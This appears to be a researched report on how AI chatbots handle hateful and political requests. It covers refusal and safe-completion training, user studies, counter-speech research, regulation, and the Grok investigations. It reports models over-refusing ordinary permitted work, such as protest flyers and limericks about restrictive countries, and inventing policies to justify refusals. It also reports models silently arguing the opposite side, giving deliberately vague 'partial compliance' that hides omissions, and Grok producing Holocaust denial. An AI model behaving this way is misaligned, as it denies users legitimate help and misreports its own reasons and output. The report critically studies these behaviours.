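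Developers can apparently keep one-sided refusals rare. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's own test of 556 pairs of prompts that differed in either political side or demographic group. Refusals were mismatched in 1.2% of the pairs, or about 7. However, the tests were mostly in English, and the report acknowledges that the model's behaviour varied by language.

### Posts that argue the opposite

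In their chapter of the study by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for a less visible kind of unequal treatment. They sampled 50 headlines from American news sites in June 2025 and had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

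None of the models refused a request. Direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but posts sometimes argued the opposite side. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" in 22% of cases. When they asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11% of cases and DeepSeek in 13%. Gemini switched sides in only 2% to 3% of cases, and Grok in 2% to 6%. GPT-4o also classified the posts, and was 89% accurate when checked against human coders. Its mistakes could explain some of the switches, but probably not the large gap between models.

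Nothing in the output showed when a model had switched to the opposing view, so someone who generated hundreds of posts automatically might publish some that argued against their own position.

The 22% figure doesn't show that the models favoured the left or the right, because "yes" and "no" don't correspond to political sides. The researchers told the models that wrote the questions to take each headline as given, so "no" was sometimes hard to defend. For example, when asked to argue that event organisers should not always prioritise safety, DeepSeek argued that they should. Mirrored prompts are a fair test only if both requests are reasonable.

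### Is it fair to refuse both sides?

A model that refused to write any speech about immigration would be perfectly even-handed by some measures. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which graded 12,318 mirrored pairs, grouped "symmetric help or symmetric decline" in one category.

Refusing all sides equally spares the company from deciding who is right. If it helped only the side it considered more accurate or less dangerous, it would be settling political disputes for a very large number of users. But a campaigner who writes poorly or works in a second language loses real help when the model refuses, while a party with paid speechwriters hardly notices. The refusals also leave everyone with less information. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore treats a refusal as a missing answer in its main results, and separately shows what happens if refusals count as the midpoint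 between two views. The midpoint makes sense for a reply that explains both sides, but not for a refusal that explains neither.

Refusing both sides is hardest to defend when one request depends on a falsehood. Greene and Shapiro asked four models for five posts about the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and all four switched sides on the one that was supposed to play down the need for evidence before naming politicians as his associates. Few people would want a model to refuse the opposite post too, since it would only ask for evidence.

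The model could instead apply the same standard of accuracy to both requests. It would write each post, leave out claims it had good reason to think false, and tell the user what it had omitted. One post might lose more material than the other, but not because of its conclusion. This works less well when the facts are disputed. The athletes post and its opposite both depend on evidence about physical advantage, and a model that wrongly treated that evidence as settled would favour one side while appearing only to correct errors.

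When requests carry unequal risk, it isn't always obvious what the mirrored request should be. All four models also resisted some posts about LGBT people, including posts that denigrated bisexual people. The better comparison for those is a post that denigrates heterosexual people, because a post defending bisexual people attacks nobody and it would be absurd to refuse it too. A model that refuses both denigrating posts is applying its rule equally, even though it would look biased in a test that swapped only the stance. For the athletes post, swapping the stance is the right test, since a writer can argue either side without demeaning anyone.

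Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the same phrase can do very different amounts of harm depending on whom it targets, and the Rabat factors include social context for that reason. Someone who accepts Waldron's argument about dignity might therefore want a filter to be stricter about attacks on a group that people already target. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block for most groups but 19 times as bad for this one, the threshold formula gives 0.1 for most groups and 0.05 for this one.

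The lower threshold would also block more harmless text that names the group, much of it written by the group's own members. The company would have to decide which groups were in danger, and Strossen expects that kind of discretion to be used against minorities. These drawbacks may be acceptable when an agent is about to post text about a group that has just suffered violence. They are much harder to justify in a private conversation, where the person most likely to ask about the group may be one of its members.

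## Replies between compliance and refusal

International human rights law permits a restriction on speech only if no less intrusive measure would work. A company that applied this standard to its chatbot would have to consider other responses to a doubtful request before having the chatbot refuse it.

### From an answer to a closed account

The table lists seven possible replies to the history teacher who wants a radio speech in the style of 1930s propaganda, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

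| Reply | What the teacher receives |
|---|---|
| Answer | The speech |
| Answer with context | The speech, with notes on its techniques and false claims |
| Describe without advocating | An account of how such speeches worked |
| Milder version | A speech without the slurs or the call to action |
| Ask the purpose | A question, then perhaps the speech |
| Refuse with a reason | The rule that rules it out, and perhaps a pointer to an archive |
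| Refuse and act on the account | A refusal, plus a warning or suspension |

The order is debatable. A question could rank above the milder version, because it requires only one more message from the teacher and may still lead to the full speech. If the model softens the speech without marking the change, the result may be worse than a refusal, as with a softened translation.

### How safe-completion training works

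OpenAI trains its models to choose among several of these replies. It calls the method safe-completion and describes it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's earlier training rewarded a model for deciding correctly whether to comply or refuse. The correct decision depended on the intent that the request seemed to reveal, so the wording mattered too much. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

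Safe-completion training judges the reply instead:

1. The researchers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. The model answers fully, gives only general help, or declines with a brief reason and some alternatives.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, throws out unsafe answers.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the request and train the chatbot to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. The chatbot thereby learns to apply the policy without having it in front of it.
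4. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies to requests, and scoring models rate each reply for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product, r = h × s.

A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by giving clear reasons and useful alternatives. The invented scores below show how this might work for the user who wants a leaflet calling for an attack on a religious minority.

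| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the leaflet | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines, explains why and offers to draft a complaint to the council | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Writes a hostile leaflet without the call to attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Refusal training would have treated the one-sentence refusal as a complete success. Here it scores low, so the model has a reason to offer something better. But the hostile leaflet scores slightly higher than the constructive refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, yet because their method multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, a model can make up for a small violation by being more helpful. A company that used this method to prevent incitement to hatred would need to give borderline replies quite low safety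 scores.

### Was hate speech tested?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, of which roughly 1,200 (about 14%) concerned hate or harassment. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first major model trained to give safe completions.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the two models. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on malicious ones overall, though it rose noticeably on those about hate.

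Safe replies to malicious requests also became more helpful, by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale in the controlled comparison. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that educates the user about safety scores 2. Much of the gain could therefore come from replacing bare refusals with safety advice.

Human reviewers preferred the new approach too. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They rated its reply more helpful 53% of the time, and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30% of the time. But they reviewed only requests about illicit behaviour, and most of the ambiguous requests in the main test were also of that kind. The results therefore provide little evidence about the novelist's monologue or the historian's translation.

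The method may also work less well for incitement to hatred. With dangerous information, a model can explain the general principle and leave out the quantities. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate. But a call to attack a minority is still incitement when it is vague. The closest equivalent is to leave out the advocacy and report what propagandists claimed and how they persuaded people. That might satisfy a teacher preparing a lesson, but it would be useless to a novelist who needs dialogue for such a character.

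OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often models avoided disallowed content in difficult conversations about hate and harassment. The share rose from 0.808 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5, then dipped slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these models came after GPT-5, so the rise doesn't show how much safe-completion training contributed. OpenAI also replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations using Sol and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. For spoken requests about hate, OpenAI reported a score of 1.00 for GPT-Live-1, compared with 0.87 for its older voice mode.

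OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renames the main measure "safe completion rate", but a one-sentence refusal would still count as a safe completion. More usefully, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than earlier models to add needlessly judgmental caveats.

### How users take a refusal

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies to requests about offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. Each participant received eight requests, half with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wants to use them against a group.

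GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five forms: full compliance, a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with an alternative, and what the researchers call partial compliance. After each reply, participants rated it on 7-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

Participants liked full compliance best and bare refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Explanations and alternatives fell between these two, with explanations rated slightly higher. These findings fit a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues, summarized in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). People in that experiment found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

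Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't mention that anything is missing. It was the best-liked form of refusal, but it has a serious drawback, because users who don't know that something was withheld can't object or look elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec takes the better approach of telling the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining ones. The experiment didn't include openly partial replies, so it can't show how popular partial compliance would be if it disclosed the omission.

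Participants were also playing a role and didn't need the text, so a novelist with a deadline would probably be less satisfied with a vague monologue than they were. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to what a company should refuse, though it can help the company decide how to refuse.

Developers may have to change how they train models to get more informative refusals. Reward models score replies during training, and those that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance lowest. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing what it refuses.

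### Do a model's counter-arguments reduce hatred?

If counter-arguments from a chatbot reduced prejudice, a reply that included them could do more good than a refusal. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues published on the ADL's website, describes the most relevant experiment. The researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another talked to Claude about working from home, and the third only read that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

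On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than among those who had talked about working from home. With the warning label alone, the reduction was only about 4 points. Attitudes to Jews did not change significantly overall, but they improved by 7.3 points among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view. Roughly half of each change remained about a month later, according to the researchers' main method. In a simpler comparison of the groups, the effect on belief was still significant, but the effect on the attitudes of those 266 people was not.

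The effect seems to depend mostly on facts. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs more generally, reports that the effect persisted when the researchers disclosed the AI's persuasive goal, told it only to inform, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

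Hostility between groups may be harder to change for long. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a chatbot representing a Republican rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point scale of warmth, compared with 17 for those who had discussed cats and dogs. In a follow-up study with 1,104 people, most of the effect had faded within a week. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), GPT-4o discussed Latin American immigrants with 658 white Americans. Conversations that stressed a shared American identity made participants more willing to help immigrants, but had no significant direct effect on their behavior or their beliefs about diversity.

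All these people had agreed to take part in a study, but those who post hatred in public seem much less receptive. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes research in which counter-speech changed users' behaviour in hate-based forums only when it was hostile. In a field experiment with 2,664 users of X, standard warnings about the consequences of online misbehaviour reduced hate speech, while replies that a language model had tailored to each post did not and may have backfired. One possible reason, noted in *Echoes of Discord* (2025), is that people who post hatred may experience counter-speech as coercion and cling more firmly to their views.

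Someone who asks a chatbot for a hateful post falls between these groups. The exchange is private, so they have no audience to impress, but they want a post, not a discussion. A short factual correction seems worth including when the request rests on a false claim, such as a conspiracy theory. There is much less evidence for general remarks about tolerance, which resemble the warning label that had little effect.

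Safety guardrails can also make a model worse at arguing against hatred. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) found that they reduced the number and logical quality of supporting arguments in machine-written counter-speech, and that removing the guardrails did not make the text seem less safe.

### When context becomes a lecture

The user who wants the post about athletes knows that other people disagree. If the model adds four paragraphs of objections, it treats a lawful opinion as a problem to correct. If it works the objections into the post itself, the user has to rewrite the text or publish opinions they don't hold. This resembles compelled speech, although a user who can delete the additions is not really compelled. The problem is more serious when an agent posts directly to an account, because the user may have no chance to delete anything. A law that required companies to attach counter-arguments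 would raise the legal question of compelled speech more directly.

A company can avoid most of this by keeping its additions outside the requested text and using them only to correct factual errors. It could offer other objections in one sentence and give them only if the user wants them. OpenAI's Model Spec already lets users change many defaults, partly to avoid paternalism, and unrequested counter-arguments would fit well among these defaults.

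### Replies to the seven requests

The table suggests the least intrusive reply that seems sufficient for each test request, on the assumption that the user is telling the truth.

| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| Call to attack | Refuses with a reason and offers help with a lawful complaint |
| Athletes post | Writes it |
| Immigration speech | Writes it without vilifying immigrants |
| Villain's monologue | Writes it as part of a scene |
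| Translation | Translates faithfully and adds a note on the pamphlet's origin |
| Polite rewrite | Keeps any complaint, drops any demand for discrimination, and says so |
| Coded joke | Explains the code and asks what the user wants the joke for |

Only the leaflet requires an immediate refusal. Describing the arguments for an attack would not help the leaflet's author with anything legitimate, and a milder leaflet could still stir up hostility. The user with the coded joke may have copied the phrase without knowing what it meant, in which case an explanation may be all they need.

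The leaflet is also the only request that might justify action against an account, but a single attempt is weak evidence because the user could be testing the chatbot. Repeated attempts to obtain and distribute such leaflets would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This is less drastic than closing the account. OpenAI describes the measure as being for requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, and doesn't mention hatred. If it were applied to hatred, a wrongly flagged historian could be refused more often for reasons not apparent from any single request.

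### Softer propaganda and false purposes

Yuan and colleagues found that when safe-completion models did produce unsafe content, it tended to be less severe. That is reassuring for weapons instructions, where a missing detail can make the text useless, but less so for propaganda. As with the polite rewrite, a milder leaflet can serve a hateful campaign better than the original, and a grader could mistake its politeness for harmlessness.

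A model can reduce this risk by offering a milder version only if it would have written that version for someone who asked for it directly. Under this rule, it could offer a speech arguing for lower immigration to a user who first asked for something vicious, but not a polite demand that shops turn away an ethnic group, because it would refuse a direct request for that too.

Asking about the purpose has a different weakness, because people with bad intentions can lie. Suppose 100 people request the coded joke, 90 of them for harmless reasons. If the model asks why, 80 of the 90 reply and get the joke, while 10 give up. Of the 10 people with harmful purposes, 4 lie successfully and 6 give up. Compared with answering everyone, asking prevents 6 harmful uses but also 10 harmless ones. Compared with refusing everyone, it allows 80 harmless uses but also 4 harmful ones. Asking is the best of the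 three policies if a harmful use is between about 1.7 and 20 times as bad as the loss of a harmless one.

If 9 of the 10 lied successfully, the question would stop only 1 harmful use and would also block 10 harmless ones. Asking would then be better than answering only if a harmful use were more than 10 times as bad as a lost harmless one, and better than refusing only if it were less than about 8.9 times as bad. Both conditions can't be true at once, so asking would not be the best policy. In general, asking can be the best policy only if honest users are more likely than dishonest ones to get past the question.

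Questions about the work itself are probably better than asking why the user wants it, since a practised liar has an answer ready and an honest user may resent being asked. The model could ask a novelist who the villain is talking to and what happens next, or ask a historian to paste in the original pamphlet. Honest users can usually answer easily, and their answers improve the result, while a liar who invents a scene gets only text written for that scene.

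## Who sets the strictness: law, company, deployer or user

When a school's homework app refuses to write the history teacher's radio speech, several parties may share responsibility. The state may have outlawed such speeches, the developer may have trained its model to decline them, and the deployer (the business that built the app on the developer's model) may have chosen a strict filter. Some products also let users change the settings. These parties know different things about the request, and a mistake affects some of them more than others.

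### What the law demands

Most of the relevant laws make a company responsible for some kinds of content but let it decide where to set its filter's threshold.

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. It does not define hate speech. Content is illegal under the act if it breaks another EU or national law, so what counts as illegal can differ between Germany and France. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risk that they spread illegal content, as well as risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. In principle, a filter could therefore fall short by being too loose or too strict.

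The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159 million people who use its search function are only part of its EU audience, and that an ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The teacher's speech requires no web search, so its treatment may depend on that argument.

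The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it sets no standard for hateful text.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services, and services on which users share content, to reduce illegal content such as material that stirs up racial hatred, while having particular regard to freedom of expression. As passed, the act largely left out chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content with one another. When a bot posts on a social network, the network has to consider the intent of whoever controls the bot. This is a practical way to deal with a machine having no intent of its own, but the controller may not have foreseen the post.

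In the United States, the government would have difficulty requiring a filter for lawful hateful text if chatbot output counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. It has instead used its purchasing power to discourage ideological restrictions on output. Executive Order 14319, signed by President Trump in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order allows vendors to comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

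Under this order, a company could probably defend a narrow, published rule on incitement more easily than an unwritten habit of refusing the athletes post. But officials have to decide what counts as ideological, and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. A vendor that wanted government contracts might start avoiding whatever the current administration dislikes.

China's *Interim Measures* for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred, incites subversion or harms the country's image. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Under a related technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Limiting over-refusal is a good idea, but this limit protects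 only questions that the state considers acceptable.

| Law | What it asks for | Likely effect on a filter |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA | Very large services reduce risks from illegal content and risks to rights | Stricter, with some protection for expression |
| EU: AI Act | Developers of the most capable models reduce systemic risks | Little direct effect on hatred |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Services within its scope reduce illegal content | Stricter, with some protection for expression |
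| US: order on federal purchasing | Vendors avoid ideological judgments or disclose them | Looser on contested opinions |
| China: *Interim Measures* | Providers prevent listed content and correct the model | Much stricter, especially on politics |

The European and British duties to consider freedom of expression may have less influence than the duties to reduce illegal content. A fine under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Regulators, like companies, are also more likely to hear about a miss than about a wrongful block. If a company considers a miss 4 times as bad as a wrongful block, its threshold should be 0.2. If fear of a fine raises that ratio to 19, the threshold falls to 0.05, even though the speech does its victims no more harm than before.

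### What regulators did after Grok

On 19 September 2025, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts of that July, according to IT-Online. The Commission opened a formal investigation only four months later, after users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the issue is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network.

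That investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X had also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These are serious weaknesses in a law that relies on companies to describe their own risks first.

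The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaches of transparency duties, such as an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator also began investigating Grok, according to Sutherland (2026), in *French Prosecutors Raid X Offices and Summon Musk*. The main concerns there were sexual images and personal data.

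Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they fail on child abuse images, which few would doubt are illegal. The worry is reasonable, but success with those images wouldn't show that the same approach suits incitement to hatred. A filter can block every sexual image of a child without harming legitimate expression, but one that blocks every text resembling incitement also blocks legitimate work, such as a historian's translation of such a text.

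French prosecutors have gone further on hateful output. They began investigating X's algorithm in July 2025 and extended the investigation to Holocaust denial by Grok in November, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. X had called the original investigation "politically motivated". Investigating judges took over in May 2026. The prosecutor asked them to place Elon Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) lists complicity in Grok's denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences.

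None of this is a finding of guilt. FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X* reports that Grok later posted that its reply had been wrong and cited evidence of the gas chambers. The correction may have reduced the harm, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible for the original denial, since the chatbot wrote it and can't be punished.

Companies would often prefer that responsibility to fall on users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other people were suing xAI over what Grok had produced. A sensible division of responsibility for incitement would depend on who supplied the hateful purpose. A user who orders a leaflet calling for an attack is plainly responsible for the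 request. The case for blaming the company is much stronger when a chatbot adds hatred to a public reply that nobody asked to be hateful.

### National restrictions in models used elsewhere

A law can also affect people it doesn't bind. The Oversight Board designed its July 2026 study of political criticism to test whether models refuse more often when a country punishes such criticism, even if the user is elsewhere.

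It compared five places that enforce these laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Seven prompts then asked each model for:

- a protest flyer and a satirical limerick;
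- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest;
- an argument justifying violence against the target, and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

With ten models and five repetitions, that made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable reply. The difference between the two groups of places appeared only for flyers and ordinary limericks, where the refusal rates were the 14% and 34% already mentioned. For both groups, models refused 41% of requests for opinions. They refused 94% of requests involving violence for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

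The averages conceal large differences between models. Besides the eight in the table, the Board tested Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Flyers and limericks refused: permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
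| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king on the grounds that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. The request came from Australia, where no such law applies. The Board worries that demonstrators in Brisbane could get less help with a protest about China or Saudi Arabia than with one about Britain, and describes this as possible "censorship-by-proxy".

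The pattern is probably real. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between language models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. But the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 2.75 to 27, because there were only ten places.

Two exceptions suggest that models react to how sensitive a subject seems in their training data, and not simply to whether criticism is illegal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places, although Taiwan protects political criticism. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have swapped the labels of several other models, whose figures contradict its main results.) Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers requested about Turkey's president.

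Concern for the user's safety may also play a part. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places, though the Board cautions that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. Even if safety is the reason, a warning is useful to someone in Bangkok, but the risk there doesn't justify withholding a flyer from someone in Brisbane.

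Governments might influence models without asking companies for anything. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, describes research published in *Nature* on training data that governments have shaped. ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots, but a model can still learn the omissions of censored newspapers if they make up much of the text in a language.

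The Board's test had few prompts, all in English, and the models have since changed. The Board also used a system prompt to make the models follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made them more compliant than in ordinary products. The test didn't cover hatred, where the closest risk comes from a state that treats criticism of a religion as incitement. If models learned that standard, a former believer in a country without blasphemy laws might not get help with an essay about leaving the faith.

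### One rule for every country

A company could avoid legal complications by applying the same policy everywhere. Users would find a single policy easier to learn, and the company would have to train and test only one version of the model. The policy could also protect people in repressive countries, if the company based it on international human rights law and refused to tighten it when a government demanded that.

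A company under pressure from many governments may find it easiest to apply one worldwide rule that satisfies them all. Suppose ten countries each forbid 2% of the requests a chatbot receives. If they all forbid the same requests, the worldwide rule blocks 2%. If their bans don't overlap, it blocks 20%, so in each country 18% of all requests are blocked even though they are legal there.

This drift towards the strictest market isn't inevitable. In the Board's study, GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of places almost identically, and two models refused nothing in either. A company might also relax its rules to win customers or American government contracts, so strictness depends partly on which market it most wants to keep.

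Social networks often comply with a national ban by hiding a post only in that country. A chatbot company can similarly use a filter to apply an extra rule only to users there, but a restriction trained into the model applies wherever the model is used. The company should therefore use filters for country-specific rules and train the model to refuse only what it is prepared to refuse everywhere, such as incitement to violence.

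Even a filter limited to one country can do harm if the law violates human rights. The Oversight Board applies the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with them. For a chatbot, that could mean obeying a valid order as narrowly as possible and telling the user about it. A company that can't do that may have to choose between enforcing censorship and leaving the country, and leaving would also deprive users there of all the chatbot's other answers.

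### What deployers can adjust

The deployer often knows much more than the developer about who is asking. A university archive can reasonably allow verbatim propaganda, while an app for young children has good reasons to block it. Microsoft lets its customers set the severity at which its filters act, and a filter that applies a written policy lets each deployer write its own exceptions.

These settings mostly affect the layers around the model. A deployer can easily add restrictions but may be unable to remove existing ones. Several models in the Oversight Board's study refused many requests even with the cloud services' filters switched off. OpenAI's ban on hateful content against protected groups is also fixed, so a publisher can't remove it with a system prompt.

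Fixed limits are justified for calls to attack, because no legitimate deployer needs a chatbot that writes usable leaflets of that kind. They are harder to justify for a villain's monologue when the deployer is a publisher that knows its customers and has editors who will read the result.

Deployers have the same incentive as developers to be too strict, and a school's supplier may not know what the underlying model refuses. The Board wants developers to describe their restrictions in standard documents for business and government customers. This would at least let the supplier compare models before choosing one.

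A deployer can remove the developer's limits from an open-weight model, but publishing the weights doesn't remove them by itself. Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models are open-weight, and all three refused to write at least 30% of the flyers and limericks about the restrictive places. Somebody has to notice the problem and have the skill and money to correct it.

The same freedom removes the fixed limit on the leaflet. The developer can't close the account of someone who runs the model at home, or withdraw a copy if it discovers a dangerous fault. Courts can still punish the person who distributes the leaflet, and social networks can still remove it, so these later checks matter more for open-weight models.

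### The argument for user choice

Letting users set the strictness has several advantages. They know why they want a text, and they differ in what they find offensive. A novelist could allow slurs in dialogue, while someone recovering from abuse could block all slurs. Companies would not have to find one level that suited everyone, and a government would find it harder to control debate by pressuring a single supplier.

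Letting users set the strictness works well when they bear the consequences themselves. Someone who turns off a filter for private reading accepts the risk of an upsetting reply. This reasoning doesn't cover text written for other people. If someone generates a leaflet against a religious minority, its members have no control over the author's settings, and choosing a strict filter for their own chatbot wouldn't protect them.

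If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold formula gives 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A user who bears the full harm of a wrongful block but only a tenth of the harm from a miss would choose 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. A user who bears none of the harm from a miss would choose 1, which in effect turns the filter off. Even users who aren't hateful have reason to choose a high threshold, because the harm from a miss falls on other people.

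In private conversations, users could therefore reasonably control offensive language, unrequested counter-arguments and lawful hateful material. They should not control the limit on incitement, and an agent that posts in public should follow stricter rules than its user chose for private chats. The boundary between private and public use is imperfect, because a user can copy a private reply into a post. But applying the public rules to private chats would deny novelists and historians useful help to stop people who can often use another model.

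Many people will probably never change the default setting, so a company that offers ten levels of strictness but hides them in a menu still chooses the level for most of its users.

### Making the choice contestable

Whoever sets the strictness will make mistakes, and other people need a way to find and challenge them. Published rules are the first requirement. The Oversight Board adds that companies should disclose how they respond to government requests to change a model's output, at every stage from training to use. Otherwise a company could publish clear rules on hatred and still restrict what users can write about a king because of an undisclosed government request.

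Error rates show whether the company follows its rules. Reporting both kinds of mistake separately for each group, language and subject takes a lot of testing. If a model answers all of 300 acceptable requests, its true refusal rate could still be about 1%. Testing 300 requests for each of 13 groups in 13 languages would take 50,700 requests. A large company can afford that, but someone still has to decide which requests are acceptable.

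Telling users which rule blocked their request is difficult because a model can invent one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when it refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, though it wrote every flyer requested about the American president. Where possible, the explanation should therefore come from the system that made the decision. A filter can report the rule it applied, and the notice for a national restriction can name the country and the law. If the model declined and nobody knows why, saying only that it declined is better than citing a policy that doesn't exist.

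Social networks offer a precedent. In 2024, Meta began telling users when a government request had led it to remove a post, as its Oversight Board had recommended. The DSA also requires hosting services to give reasons for removing content that a user supplied, and lets users of online platforms appeal. But users don't supply the replies that a chatbot's filter blocks, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so these rights probably don't help the teacher whose speech a filter stopped.

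Appeals against a chatbot's filter would have to be quick to be useful, since a teacher preparing tomorrow's lesson cannot wait three weeks for a decision. The company could let the user add context, have a stronger filter that reads the policy reconsider the case at once, and have people review a sample of cases. It could also use overturned decisions as examples to correct the filter, so that one historian's successful appeal would help others with similar requests.

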